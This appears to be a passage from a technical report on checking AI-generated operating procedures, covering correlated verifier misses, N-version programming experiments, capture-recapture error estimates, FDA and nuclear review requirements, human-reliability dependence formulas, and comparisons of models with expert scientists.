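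Extra checks also produce more false alarms. For the verifier in the first section, using three independent checks instead of one would raise the chance of flagging an error-free twelve-step procedure from 46 to 84 per cent. The increase would be smaller if the checks tended to raise the same false alarms.

### Estimating the correlation from two checks

Han proposes a simple way to measure the correlation:

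1. Collect wrong answers that the generator actually produced, with people or tests confirming that they are wrong.
2. Run the verifier twice on each of them.
3. Calculate *m*₁, the average share of errors that one check misses, and *m*₂, the share that both miss.
4. Estimate the correlation as (*m*₂ − *m*₁²)/(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)).

The numerator is the share of errors that both checks miss minus the share they would both miss if they were independent. Suppose experts have marked 200 errors in a generator's procedures, each check misses 80 of them, and both miss the same 56. Then *m*₁, the share each check misses, is 0.4 and *m*₂, the share both miss, is 0.28, so the correlation is (0.28 − 0.16)/0.24, or 0.5. With only 200 errors, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.62.

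Because the errors must be the generator's own, experts first have to find them, which makes the method more expensive than it looks.

Han's rule is to repeat the check if the correlation is small, and to change the kind of check if it is large. A different kind of check might use another model family, another source of evidence or an outside tool. Han doesn't give a threshold, but one can compare the options directly. In the example, a second run of the same verifier leaves 28 per cent of the errors undetected. A different check that misses 60 per cent of errors, independently of the first, leaves 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. The weaker check is therefore the better addition if it costs no more and raises no more false alarms.

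Another model may check a procedure in much the same way as the models already used. In Song's experiment, reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of 150 planted errors, and adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total only to 87. For the tank procedure, a rule check against the factory's standard would probably add more than a third model reading the same text, because it uses information that the other checks lack.

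Two checks aren't enough to predict how well a long series would work. The last two columns of the table have the same average miss rate and correlation, so the two-check test would give the same result for both. Yet after ten checks, 11 per cent of the errors remain in one case and 25 per cent in the other. Han shows that *R* repeated checks can't reliably distinguish errors the verifier always misses from errors it misses with a probability above about 1 − 1/*R*. In a simulation, five checks could hardly distinguish errors the verifier always missed from errors it missed 97 per cent of the time, but 50 checks could.

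### What Han proved and what Han measured

The formulas, the slowing returns and the limit from invisible errors are mathematical results that depend on the model's assumptions. The main assumption is that the checks are interchangeable for errors that are equally hard to see. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one verifier, but, as Han acknowledges, it doesn't hold for a mixture of models, rule checks and people. The analysis therefore supports changing the kind of check but doesn't predict how much the change would help.

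The only measurements in the paper come from simulated data. With 4,000 simulated errors and a true correlation of 0.30, two checks gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. A model fitted to eight checks per error predicted that 95.4 per cent of released answers would be correct after five checks, against a true value of 95.3 per cent. Han generated these data from the same kind of model that the method assumes, so the results show that the estimates work when the model is right, but not that real verifiers behave this way. Han says the measurement on real pairs of generators and verifiers is still in progress.

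The closest real measurement is of one verifier judging several answers to the same question. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small Qwen model write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and marked them with fixed programs. The marking errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53 (interval 0.50 to 0.56). By a standard formula from survey sampling, averaging *k* verdicts with correlation *ρ* is equivalent to averaging *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so the eight verdicts were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

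The correlation was close to zero for answers with unit labels and about 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem was, which Xin did not separate out. Short mathematical answers are very different from procedures, but the result suggests a risk for pipelines that ask for a new draft after each rejection. If a rule check can't read a concentration given in moles per litre, it may make the same mistake on every new draft that uses those units.

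### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the majority decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the classic test of that assumption.

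Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

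Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Had they failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

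The common faults analysed all involved programs from both universities, so copying within one university does not explain the shared failures. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers.

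About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that compilers and tests may remove mostly the faults that only one programmer makes. The second explanation is the same selection effect as in Han's model, where early checks remove the easy errors and leave the hard ones.

### The dispute over the result

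Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that it used a casual programming process, classroom programmers, too little testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. They believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said that their own experiments had given different results.

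In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The later UCLA study counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their conclusion applied to one problem and didn't show that N-version programming was useless.

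The reply gives one side's account of the dispute, but it also reports an experiment that is better evidence than either side's arguments. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The original result is therefore hard to blame on one careless experiment.

Using multiple versions still made failures much rarer, but not nearly as rare as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. In the reply's figures, the average program in the 1986 experiment failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. With independent failures, the average group of three would have failed on about one in a million.

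*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even though different agents had written them in different languages.

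Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which had 10,469 failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. In the worst groups of three, the majority was still wrong on 419 inputs.

These experiments tested programs that solve a problem, whereas a verifier judges someone else's solution, so they don't provide a miss rate for procedure checking. They do show that working separately doesn't guarantee independent mistakes, even for people who never meet or models from different companies. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software with extremely low failure rates, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to take it for granted.

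### Estimating the errors that remain

Two imperfect checks can also help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one verifier finds 30 errors in a set of procedures, another finds 25, and 15 of these are the same. The second verifier found half of the 30 errors that the first found. If it also found half of all the errors, there are 50 in total. Together, the verifiers found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40, so about 10 remain.

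If one verifier finds *n*₁ errors, another finds *n*₂, and *c* of these are found by both, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*c*. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using it in 1992 to estimate the faults left after an inspection.

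The method assumes that each verifier is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other finds it. This assumption fails when misses are correlated. Both verifiers tend to find the easy errors, so the overlap is large and the second verifier seems more thorough than it is. In the example, suppose the procedures also contained 20 errors that neither verifier could detect. The counts of 30, 25 and 15 would be the same, but 30 errors would remain instead of 10.

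The beta model shows how large the mistake can be. If there are 100 errors, each check misses 40 per cent, and the correlation is 0.5, then each check finds 60 errors, and both find 48 of the same ones. The estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 48 = 75. Together the checks find 72 errors, so the method gives an estimate of three remaining errors when there are 28.

Song's data allow a test of the formula on real reviews. For the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews, it estimates a total of about 102 planted errors (56 × 64 ÷ 35), which would leave 17 that neither model found. The actual number was 65. In a smaller case study, the same two models reviewed analyses of 12 news articles in which the fact-checking site PolitiFact had documented 43 errors. Over three reviews each, Claude found 24 and GPT-5.4 found 33, with 20 in common. The formula estimates that both models missed about three errors, but they missed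 six.

Someone must confirm the flags before counting them, because false alarms that only one verifier raises increase *n*₁ or *n*₂ without increasing the overlap, which pushes the estimate up. In the news study, about 85 per cent of the flags were false alarms. The estimate will also be too high if the verifiers specialise. If one checks quantities and the other checks the order of steps, they may find few of the same errors even if together they miss very little.

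Studies of human software inspections show similar problems. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that, with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used naturally occurring errors in requirements documents from a student course. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

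For a pipeline with two general-purpose verifiers and confirmed errors, the estimate of remaining errors is most safely treated as a minimum. An estimate of 10 is a good reason to hold the procedures back, but an estimate near zero is weak evidence that they are ready to release.

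## How reliable is human checking, and what do regulators require of it?

The most obvious way to add a different kind of check is to ask a person, who can read a draft as a model does but can also try it out on the equipment. US rules for medicines require people to check certain documents even if a model has already checked them.

### Four ways to check a procedure

People mostly check new procedures in four ways. In a technical review, someone who knows the process compares the draft with the plant's standards, drawings and limits. In a walk-through, someone takes the draft to the equipment and goes through each step without performing it. In a trial run, operators follow the draft under safe conditions, for example with water in place of cleaning chemicals. For a second signature, another person checks the finished document and signs it.

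The table gives a rough judgement, not a measurement, of what each method would do for the tank procedure.

| Method | Would probably find | Could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review | Sodium hydroxide at 20 per cent when the factory's standard allows 2 | A valve that the operator can't reach |
| Walk-through at the tank | A valve whose label differs from the text | The wrong strength of sodium hydroxide |
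| Trial run with water | The mismatch between 150 and 200 litres, because the pump runs dry early | The missing rinse, because water leaves no acid behind |
| Second signature | Slips in figures, if the second person recalculates them | A rule that neither person knows |

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) explains how evaluators of nuclear control rooms divide such work into verification and validation. In verification, in this narrower sense, someone, usually an expert, compares a design with an accepted standard. Validation means watching real users work with the design. Early on, operators might think aloud while they run through a scenario. Later, evaluators measure how many operators complete the task and how long they take.

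A technical review is verification in this sense, and a trial run is validation. A verifier model that reads a draft can only do verification. Running the procedure in a digital twin comes closer to validation, but it doesn't show whether a tired operator would understand the steps.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a guide to control-room design that includes a phase for verification and validation. According to Boring and colleagues, the guide relies almost entirely on one large test of the whole system near the end. Their own scheme adds 11 other kinds of evaluation, from reviewing the requirements before design starts to tracking how operators perform once the system is in use. For procedures, tracking operators seems easy to neglect, but it can reveal errors that every earlier check missed, such as when operators keep crossing out step 9 and writing in an amount.

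### Reviewing a procedure that runs as software

US nuclear plants must control how they issue and change procedures, including who reviews and approves them, and must make sure the right version reaches the place where it is used. In *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, Ulrich, Folk and colleagues describe what happens to this control when a procedure becomes interactive software. They worked with procedure writers, operators and records staff to convert three paper procedures for a reactor test site at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

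A reviewer of a paper procedure can see nearly everything the operator will see, but parts of a software procedure appear only during use, such as a branch that opens at a certain temperature or a step that only a supervisor can complete. A change to the branching can send the operator down a different path while the words stay almost the same. Writers may also reuse one block of steps in many procedures, so a single edit affects all of them.

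Ulrich and colleagues concluded that reviewers need a fixed, readable copy that shows changes to the logic as well as to the text. They also wrote a template and a guide that limit which software features a writer may use. The project was a prototype, and they did not measure whether reviewers found more errors with these aids.

The same problem arises in pipelines that turn a written protocol into machine commands, as LabCompiler does. A reviewer who approves the text has not approved the commands unless they can read those too. If they saw only the sentence about adding dye to every occupied well, they would not know whether one of the resulting transfers went to the wrong well.

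### What the US drug rules require

The US rules for making medicines specify who must check a document, but they don't set a standard for how many errors the checker must find. Several checks apply before a batch reaches patients:

- One person prepares, dates and signs the master production record, and a second person independently checks, dates and signs it, under eCFR's *§ 211.186 Master production and control records*.
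- The quality control unit, a group within the company, approves or rejects every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. This is paragraph (c) of eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*.
- For each batch, the company makes an accurate copy of the master record, and someone checks, dates and signs the copy, under eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records*.
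- The quality control unit also has the authority to review production records for errors and to make sure that the company has fully investigated any that occurred.

The master production record is the template for making one product at one batch size. It lists the ingredients and their weights, the expected yield, the containers and labels, and complete instructions for manufacturing, sampling and testing. It must also give the highest and lowest yields that the company will accept without an investigation. A rule check could confirm that both yield limits are present and that each ingredient has a weight in consistent units, but deciding whether the instructions are complete takes judgement.

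The tank procedure would need approval from the quality control unit, because leftover acid or hormone could affect a drug's purity. The second-person check in § 211.186 covers master production records, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a separate cleaning procedure, though a factory could choose to require the check there too.

§ 211.186 doesn't define "independently", so two colleagues who trained together and read the same draft in the same hour could both sign it and seem to comply. It does refer to persons, so a verifier model's approval could not replace either signature. When a generator writes the record, the person who signs as its preparer may never have worked out the weights or the order of steps, and is then really its first reviewer. The company still has two signatures, but nobody has done the original work that a second person could check against their own calculation.

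### The Purolea case

The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. The company made homeopathic products, including one sold for shingles and another for genital herpes. It told the investigators that it used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records that would comply with FDA requirements. The FDA sent the company a warning letter on 2 April 2026. According to BioSpace, a biotechnology news site, the letter appears to be the agency's first to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing.

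The FDA wrote that a company that uses AI to help create documents must make sure they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It said Purolea had violated § 211.22(c) by not reviewing its AI-written documents for this. The agency did not cite a particular wrong figure or missing step in any of them.

It did give one example of overreliance. A company must validate its manufacturing process before distributing a drug, which means gathering evidence that the process reliably produces what it should. Purolea had not done this, and said the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

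AI was only one of the factory's problems. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that exposed production to the outdoors when open. The company released products without testing them for microbes and relied on its suppliers' test certificates without confirming that the certificates were reliable. Its quality unit failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Purolea would have broken the rules even if people had written its documents, so the case is weak evidence of how often AI-written procedures are wrong in a well-run factory.

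The same staff might not have caught this omission in a review, because people, like verifier models, are unlikely to notice that a requirement is missing if they have never heard of it. The FDA's advice to the company partly addresses this by recommending a qualified outside consultant and a full audit if production resumes.

Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The agency also asked how the company would verify the unexpired products it had already distributed.

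### How much review is enough?

The words "any output" matter to companies that use AI to save time. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, raises the question of how much review the FDA requires and discusses the possibility that people could review less as a company gathers evidence that its tool is reliable. This could encourage better tools. But until the FDA clarifies its position, quality staff have little reason to cut their review, since they may be held responsible for any violation.

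In remarks reproduced in the article, Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, said that an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any AI output before anyone acts on it. He added that the agency would treat overreliance on AI as a violation. His remarks don't specify how closely the expert must read the output.

Lawyers don't see the case as the start of separate rules for AI. James Boiani, also of Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that it was a traditional enforcement action over missing oversight. Vernessa Pollard of DLA Piper said that the FDA expects companies to validate AI software for each specific manufacturing use and to keep a person involved. She expects more detailed guidance within one to two years. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an attorney as saying that the letter does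 not mean the agency opposes AI.

Reducing review as reliability improves is sensible in principle, but reliability is hard to establish. Suppose a company carefully reviews 300 AI-written procedures and finds no serious error. Even if its reviewers would have caught every such error, as many as 1 per cent of the tool's procedures could still contain one, at 95 per cent confidence. If they would have caught only half, the figure rises to 2 per cent. A company therefore needs to know how many serious errors its reviewers miss before it decides how much human review to drop.

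A single reliability figure would also hide differences between kinds of error. A tool might handle quantities almost perfectly and still omit requirements. The reviewer could then reasonably stop recalculating volumes and use the time to look for missing steps, which would be better than cutting every part of the review by half.

The article also discusses whether the FDA could assess AI tools itself, so that each manufacturer would not have to validate them. The agency has occasionally approved products that manufacturers use for quality control, most notably a reagent for detecting bacterial toxins. According to the article, a voluntary programme is more likely than direct regulation. Either could save a lot of duplicated work, but assessing the tool alone would not show whether it had the right limits for a particular factory's tank.

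### When language models in nuclear plants need human evaluation

Boring and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory ask when people need to supplement automated tests of a language model. Nuclear organisations already use such models to write procedures, among other things. Their framework, GAINE, divides a model's life cycle into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. In each phase, developers can verify the model, validate it, or compare it with other models and earlier versions. Each of the 12 combinations of phase and check has an automated form and a human form.

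The framework lists nine situations in which human evaluation is indispensable. Several of them apply directly to written procedures:

- There is no objective measure of whether the output is correct and complete.
- People will use the output in safety-critical work, where an error could do harm.
- The model may hide a lack of knowledge behind a plausible answer, such as a normal-looking concentration.
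- The model usually performs well but fails in particular contexts.
- Someone wants to use the model for a purpose outside its original scope.
- The model takes over a task that people used to do.

Almost any AI-written operating procedure for a hazardous process would probably meet at least the first two conditions. Under GAINE, people would therefore need to certify the output even if the model had scored well on automated tests.

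The framework does allow less evaluation in some cases. Boring and colleagues describe a graded approach, in which the effort depends on the risk. For example, a small update to an established model may need only a few tests. This differs from basing the amount of review on the tool's reliability alone. A factory following this approach would keep full human review of a procedure for handling hot sodium hydroxide however reliable its tool became, but could relax the review of a procedure for restocking gloves.

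Boring and colleagues argue that automated tests aren't enough, citing an evaluation of small language models that find and summarise NRC documents. Models could score well on the automated measures and still have shortcomings when people used them. Boring and colleagues mention this result only briefly and give no figures.

GAINE is a proposal from researchers, not an NRC requirement. It helps developers decide when to use human evaluation, but leaves the choice of methods to later guidance. It assumes that experts can recognise a plausible but wrong output, and gives no measurement of how often they do.

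### What a second person adds

In hazardous industries, people generally have more confidence in two-person checks than the evidence supports. Nuclear engineers do have a standard way to account for the chance that the second person repeats the first one's mistake, though. Swain and Guttmann describe it in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), a draft for the NRC. They start with the chance that a person fails at a task considered on its own, then raise it to account for a failure at the previous task, using one of five levels of dependence: zero, low, moderate, high or complete.

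They illustrate the levels with a tax return. Dependence is complete when a customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, because the firm has no other information and will repeat the error. If the customer and the firm each prepare the return separately, their arithmetic errors have zero dependence. If a person adds up a column and immediately adds it again in the same direction, the two attempts have high dependence. Adding it in the opposite direction lowers the dependence but doesn't remove it, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times.

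The same two checks can be independent for one kind of error and dependent for another. Swain and Guttmann suggest that someone who rechecks their own work after a day will redo the arithmetic from scratch, but will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. In the tank procedure, a second person who recalculates the volumes may well catch a slip. But if the factory's standard is unclear about whether 2 per cent is by weight or by volume, two people with the same training could easily make the same wrong choice.

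Swain and Guttmann offer guidelines rather than fixed rules for choosing a level of dependence. Dependence is greater when two tasks are close together in time or place, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. They advise an analyst who is unsure between two levels to choose the higher one. They consider complete dependence between two people unusual, and zero dependence even more unusual.

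By these guidelines, dependence would be fairly high if a colleague on the same shift countersigned the tank procedure straight after the writer. It would probably be lower if a specialist from another department checked the procedure the next day, starting from the factory's standard rather than the draft.

### The formulas and a worked case

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the handbook's formulas and show that one expression covers them all. If *k* is the chance that the second check misses an error when considered on its own, and *a* is the degree of dependence, then

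chance that the second check misses an error the first has missed = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

When *a* is 0, a miss by the first check doesn't change the second check's chance of missing the same error, and when *a* is 1, the second check misses every error the first one missed. The table applies the formulas to a second check that misses 10 per cent of errors on its own. The last column assumes that the first check also misses 10 per cent, so 100 of every 1,000 errors reach the second.

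| Level of dependence | *a* | Formula | Second check misses, once the first has missed | Errors left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 10% | 10 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 22.9 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Under high dependence, the probability that the second check misses an error is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. It then catches 45 of the 100 errors that reach it, where an independent check would catch 90. The second check is still worth having in a factory that handles dangerous chemicals, but anyone who assumed independence would expect 10 errors to remain instead of 55.

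Dependence makes a bigger relative difference when the checkers are careful. If the second check misses only 1 per cent of errors when it is independent of the first, low dependence raises that rate to about 6 per cent and high dependence raises it to about 50 per cent. This is another reason to change the kind of check when dependence is high, as Han advises.

When both checks have the same miss rate, *a* equals the correlation between misses that Han's method estimates. Low dependence is then a correlation of 0.05, moderate about 0.14 and high 0.5. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 for leading models choosing between responses, which would be slightly above "high" on this scale.

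### When one mistake defeats several checks

The formulas don't suit every case, and Swain and Guttmann sometimes estimated the probabilities directly. In one of their examples, a technician sets up test equipment and uses it to check three instrument settings. They put the chance of a faulty set-up at 1 per cent. If the set-up is faulty, the first setting appears to need adjusting, and the technician adjusts it without suspicion. They estimated a 90 per cent chance that he would become suspicious and discover his mistake when the second setting also appeared to need adjusting. Otherwise, he would adjust both the second and the third.

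The chance that all three settings are wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the technician had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting each setting wrong, the chance would be one in a million.

A misprint in the factory's cleaning standard could make several checks miss the same error. If the standard gave the limit as 20 per cent, a generator, a rule check and two careful people could all use that figure and accept step 5. They might discover the mistake only if someone compared the figure with the manufacturer's instructions or noticed that the factory was using ten times as much sodium hydroxide as before.

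### Where the dependence figures come from

Swain and Guttmann chose the values for low, moderate and high dependence because they gave believable results. They first considered a logarithmic scale, but it made joint failures seem unrealistically rare. They also rejected values of roughly 25, 50 and 75 per cent, because the step from zero to low dependence was too large. They called the final figures "interim values" and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

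Engineers still use the formulas unchanged after more than four decades, although Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the values. In 2021, the NRC published a newer model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, such as what information people have. According to Yang and Park, alternative methods have mostly stayed in research.

Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from real errors. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor and looked at pairs of actions by the same student. Their estimates for eight pairs ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, all above the handbook's value for moderate dependence.

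These estimates are probably too high. Each of the eight pairs includes at least one trial in which the student failed both actions, and each estimate depends on only one or two such trials out of 12 to 16. Yang and Park also assumed that, if the two actions were independent, a student would fail the second only 0.1 per cent of the time. They took this figure from another reliability method because the failure rates in their own data already include the effects of earlier actions. For one pair with an estimated dependence of 53 per cent, however, students failed the second action in about a third of all trials, and using that rate instead of 0.1 per cent lowers the estimate to about 30 per cent.

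The data give some support to the handbook's guideline about place. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different areas of the display. But it was about 28 points higher when they required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because one action led directly to the other, as when an operator diagnoses a problem and then acts on it. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary. It also concerns one person doing two tasks in a row, so it isn't direct evidence about one person checking another's work.

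A factory that uses the table would therefore do better to treat it as a range than to pick one level of dependence. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors, about 15 of every 1,000 errors would get through both when dependence is low, and about 55 when it is high. The factory could narrow this range by adapting Han's two-check test to a pair of its own reviewers.

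## How do verifier models compare with human experts?

A factory that wants to replace one of its two reviewers with a model needs to know how well the model and the reviewer perform on the same material. OpenAI has given models and laboratory scientists the same questions about faulty protocols. The models now do better than most of the scientists on one of these tests and about as well as a typical scientist on another.

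### Scores on the same questions

For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote out 52 biological protocols that they had used. If they had adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially, so a model could not have seen the text online. They wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduces a realistic mistake, such as homogenising a sample badly, and describes the failed result. The person or model has to identify and correct the mistake. Twelve other PhD experts took the test to provide a human baseline.

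ProtocolQA Open-Ended is based on 108 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench. OpenAI removed the answer options and gave the questions to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. The protocols are common published ones, and the errors in them are glaring. A third test, from the non-profit SecureBio, covers virology. Each question presents a laboratory scenario with four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick every true statement and no false one.

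OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the newest scores, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has the scores from two months earlier. All figures in the table are percentages. The 80th percentile is the score that about one expert in five exceeded.

| Test | Experts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 (80th percentile) | 48.0 | 48.4 | 63.5 |
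| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 42 (median), 54 (80th percentile) | 43.5 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1 (mean), 31 (80th percentile) | 55.5 | 55.8 | 63.1 |

The models overtook the experts on TroubleshootingBench within a year. When OpenAI introduced the test in August 2025, all the models it tested, including its best, o3, scored below the expert baseline of 36.4 per cent. Progress among more recent models is less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra barely improved on Sol. OpenAI thinks the test may be approaching saturation, the point at which it no longer separates better models from worse ones, and may retire it. Saturation would be odd when the best models get about half the questions right, unless many of the remaining questions have no single clear answer or the models refuse to answer them.

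Refusals explain part of the result. OpenAI uses these tests to judge whether a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it trains its models to decline some of the questions. It therefore also publishes a score that counts refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating the danger. That score overstates a model's usefulness as a verifier, because a model that refuses to read a procedure can't find errors in it. The gap between Astra's two scores implies that it refused about 15 per cent of the questions. If the other score gives refusals zero, Astra was right on about 57 per cent of the questions it answered. A virology laboratory would need a person to check the drafts the model refused.

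### Which experts?

Astra's lead over the experts on TroubleshootingBench is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 156 questions, the 95 per cent interval around Astra's score is about eight points either way, and up to 14 points if Astra tends to get the three questions on each protocol all right or all wrong. The human figure is even less certain, because the 80th percentile of 12 people depends mainly on the second- and third-best scores.

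On ProtocolQA, Astra's score of 41.4 per cent is about level with the median scientist and well below the 80th percentile, which is 54 per cent. In 2025, OpenAI described the same 54 per cent as a "consensus" baseline, which would normally mean the pooled answer of a group and not the score of one strong individual. The two can differ a lot. On a fourth test, with 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63 per cent, while the experts' most common answers scored 80 per cent. A model that matches a good individual may therefore still do worse than the most common answers of a group.

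The scientists compare better with the models when the errors are glaring, which is a little surprising. This may be because ProtocolQA uses common methods that many scientists know, whereas TroubleshootingBench questions are about details of another laboratory's private method. The people who review a tank-cleaning procedure usually know the tank, so they might do better against a model than the TroubleshootingBench scores suggest. But different experts took the two tests, so this is only a guess.

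### Explaining a known failure and searching for an unknown one

All these tests leave out most of what a reviewer has to do before release. A TroubleshootingBench question about the tank procedure might say that the factory cleaned the tank as instructed and the next batch came out too acidic. Any competent reader would then go straight to steps 9 to 11 and soon notice that nobody rinses out the acid.

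Before release, the reviewer has no spoiled batch to narrow the search, so they have to check all twelve steps and be able to conclude that a step is fine. Every TroubleshootingBench question contains a mistake, so the benchmark doesn't test whether experts or models raise false alarms on sound protocols. Many verifiers have more trouble avoiding false alarms than finding mistakes, as the BioPRM test showed.

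Removing the hint could also lower people's and models' scores by different amounts. A person may get tired halfway through an 80-step procedure, while a model may read every step and flag far too many. The troubleshooting scores are good evidence that current models know enough to explain many laboratory failures, but they provide little evidence of whether a model or an experienced engineer would find more of the errors in an unmarked draft.

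### Agreement with experts on solar-cell records

Another way to compare verifiers with experts is to check whether they reach the same verdicts on the same items. Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifiedLab*, tested this on records that models had extracted from papers about perovskite solar cells, which are made from crystalline materials. Each record describes a paper's best cell in 97 fields, such as its layers, the concentrations of its ingredients and how its makers tested its stability. The errors in the records occurred naturally during extraction.

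The measurement had four stages:

1. Experts filled in the fields for 150 papers independently and resolved their disagreements, before any verifier ran.
2. A generator extracted its own values from the same papers.
3. For each field, the verifier received the generator's value, the experts' value and a rule for comparing them. It then reported whether the two agreed, or whether a value was missing, unsupported or wrong.
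4. The researchers compared these verdicts with the experts' verdicts on 1,940 fields from one collection and 1,460 from another.

Three OpenAI models agreed with the experts most of the time without the written rules. Adding the rules, which covered synonyms, units, rounding and the order of layers, brought the models within a few decisions per thousand of full agreement and improved the weakest model most.

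This result is impressive, but the task was easier than reviewing a procedure because the verifier was given the correct value. For the tank procedure, this would be like checking step 5 with the factory's limit printed beside it. Difficulties would come mainly from wording. For example, if the standard allows sodium hydroxide at 2 per cent weight by volume and the draft specifies 0.5 moles per litre, a verifier without a conversion rule might reject the draft even though the two concentrations are the same.

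Agreement can also be high even when a verifier checks nothing. In a related test, a program could settle 4,502 of 9,700 fields without a model because at least one of the two values was missing. Among the rest, only about 550 pairs really differed. A verifier that accepted every pair it was given would have scored about 92 per cent overall while missing every wrong value the generator filled in.

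That second test covered ten smaller open models and used the audited verdicts of one OpenAI model, o3, as the reference. Nearly every verdict that the rules changed went from rejection to acceptance, so the rules mostly removed false alarms. Two of the ten models had the opposite problem of accepting wrong values, and the rules did not help them. Yao and colleagues explain that their rules described equivalent values in more detail than unacceptable ones. A factory writing rules for a verifier would need plenty of rules about what to reject, such as "a rinse before the acid does not replace a rinse after it".

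Yao and colleagues then applied the system to 10,258 papers. Experts had not recorded the correct values for all of these, so the close agreement measured earlier doesn't show how accurate the verdicts were here. Two models judged every field, and their accuracy figures differed by less than one point in every category. This is only weak evidence that the verdicts were right, because two models can make the same mistakes, and one of them had also written the records.

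Nearly the same fields were difficult for all 18 generators in the study. The generators tended to recover a number that a paper states once, but had trouble with values tied to a particular layer, processing step or test. A similar error in the tank procedure would be giving the acid rinse the 20 minutes meant for the sodium hydroxide. Yao and colleagues suggest accepting simple exact matches automatically and having experts check ordered sequences and complicated concentrations, but they have not tested this division of labour from start to finish.

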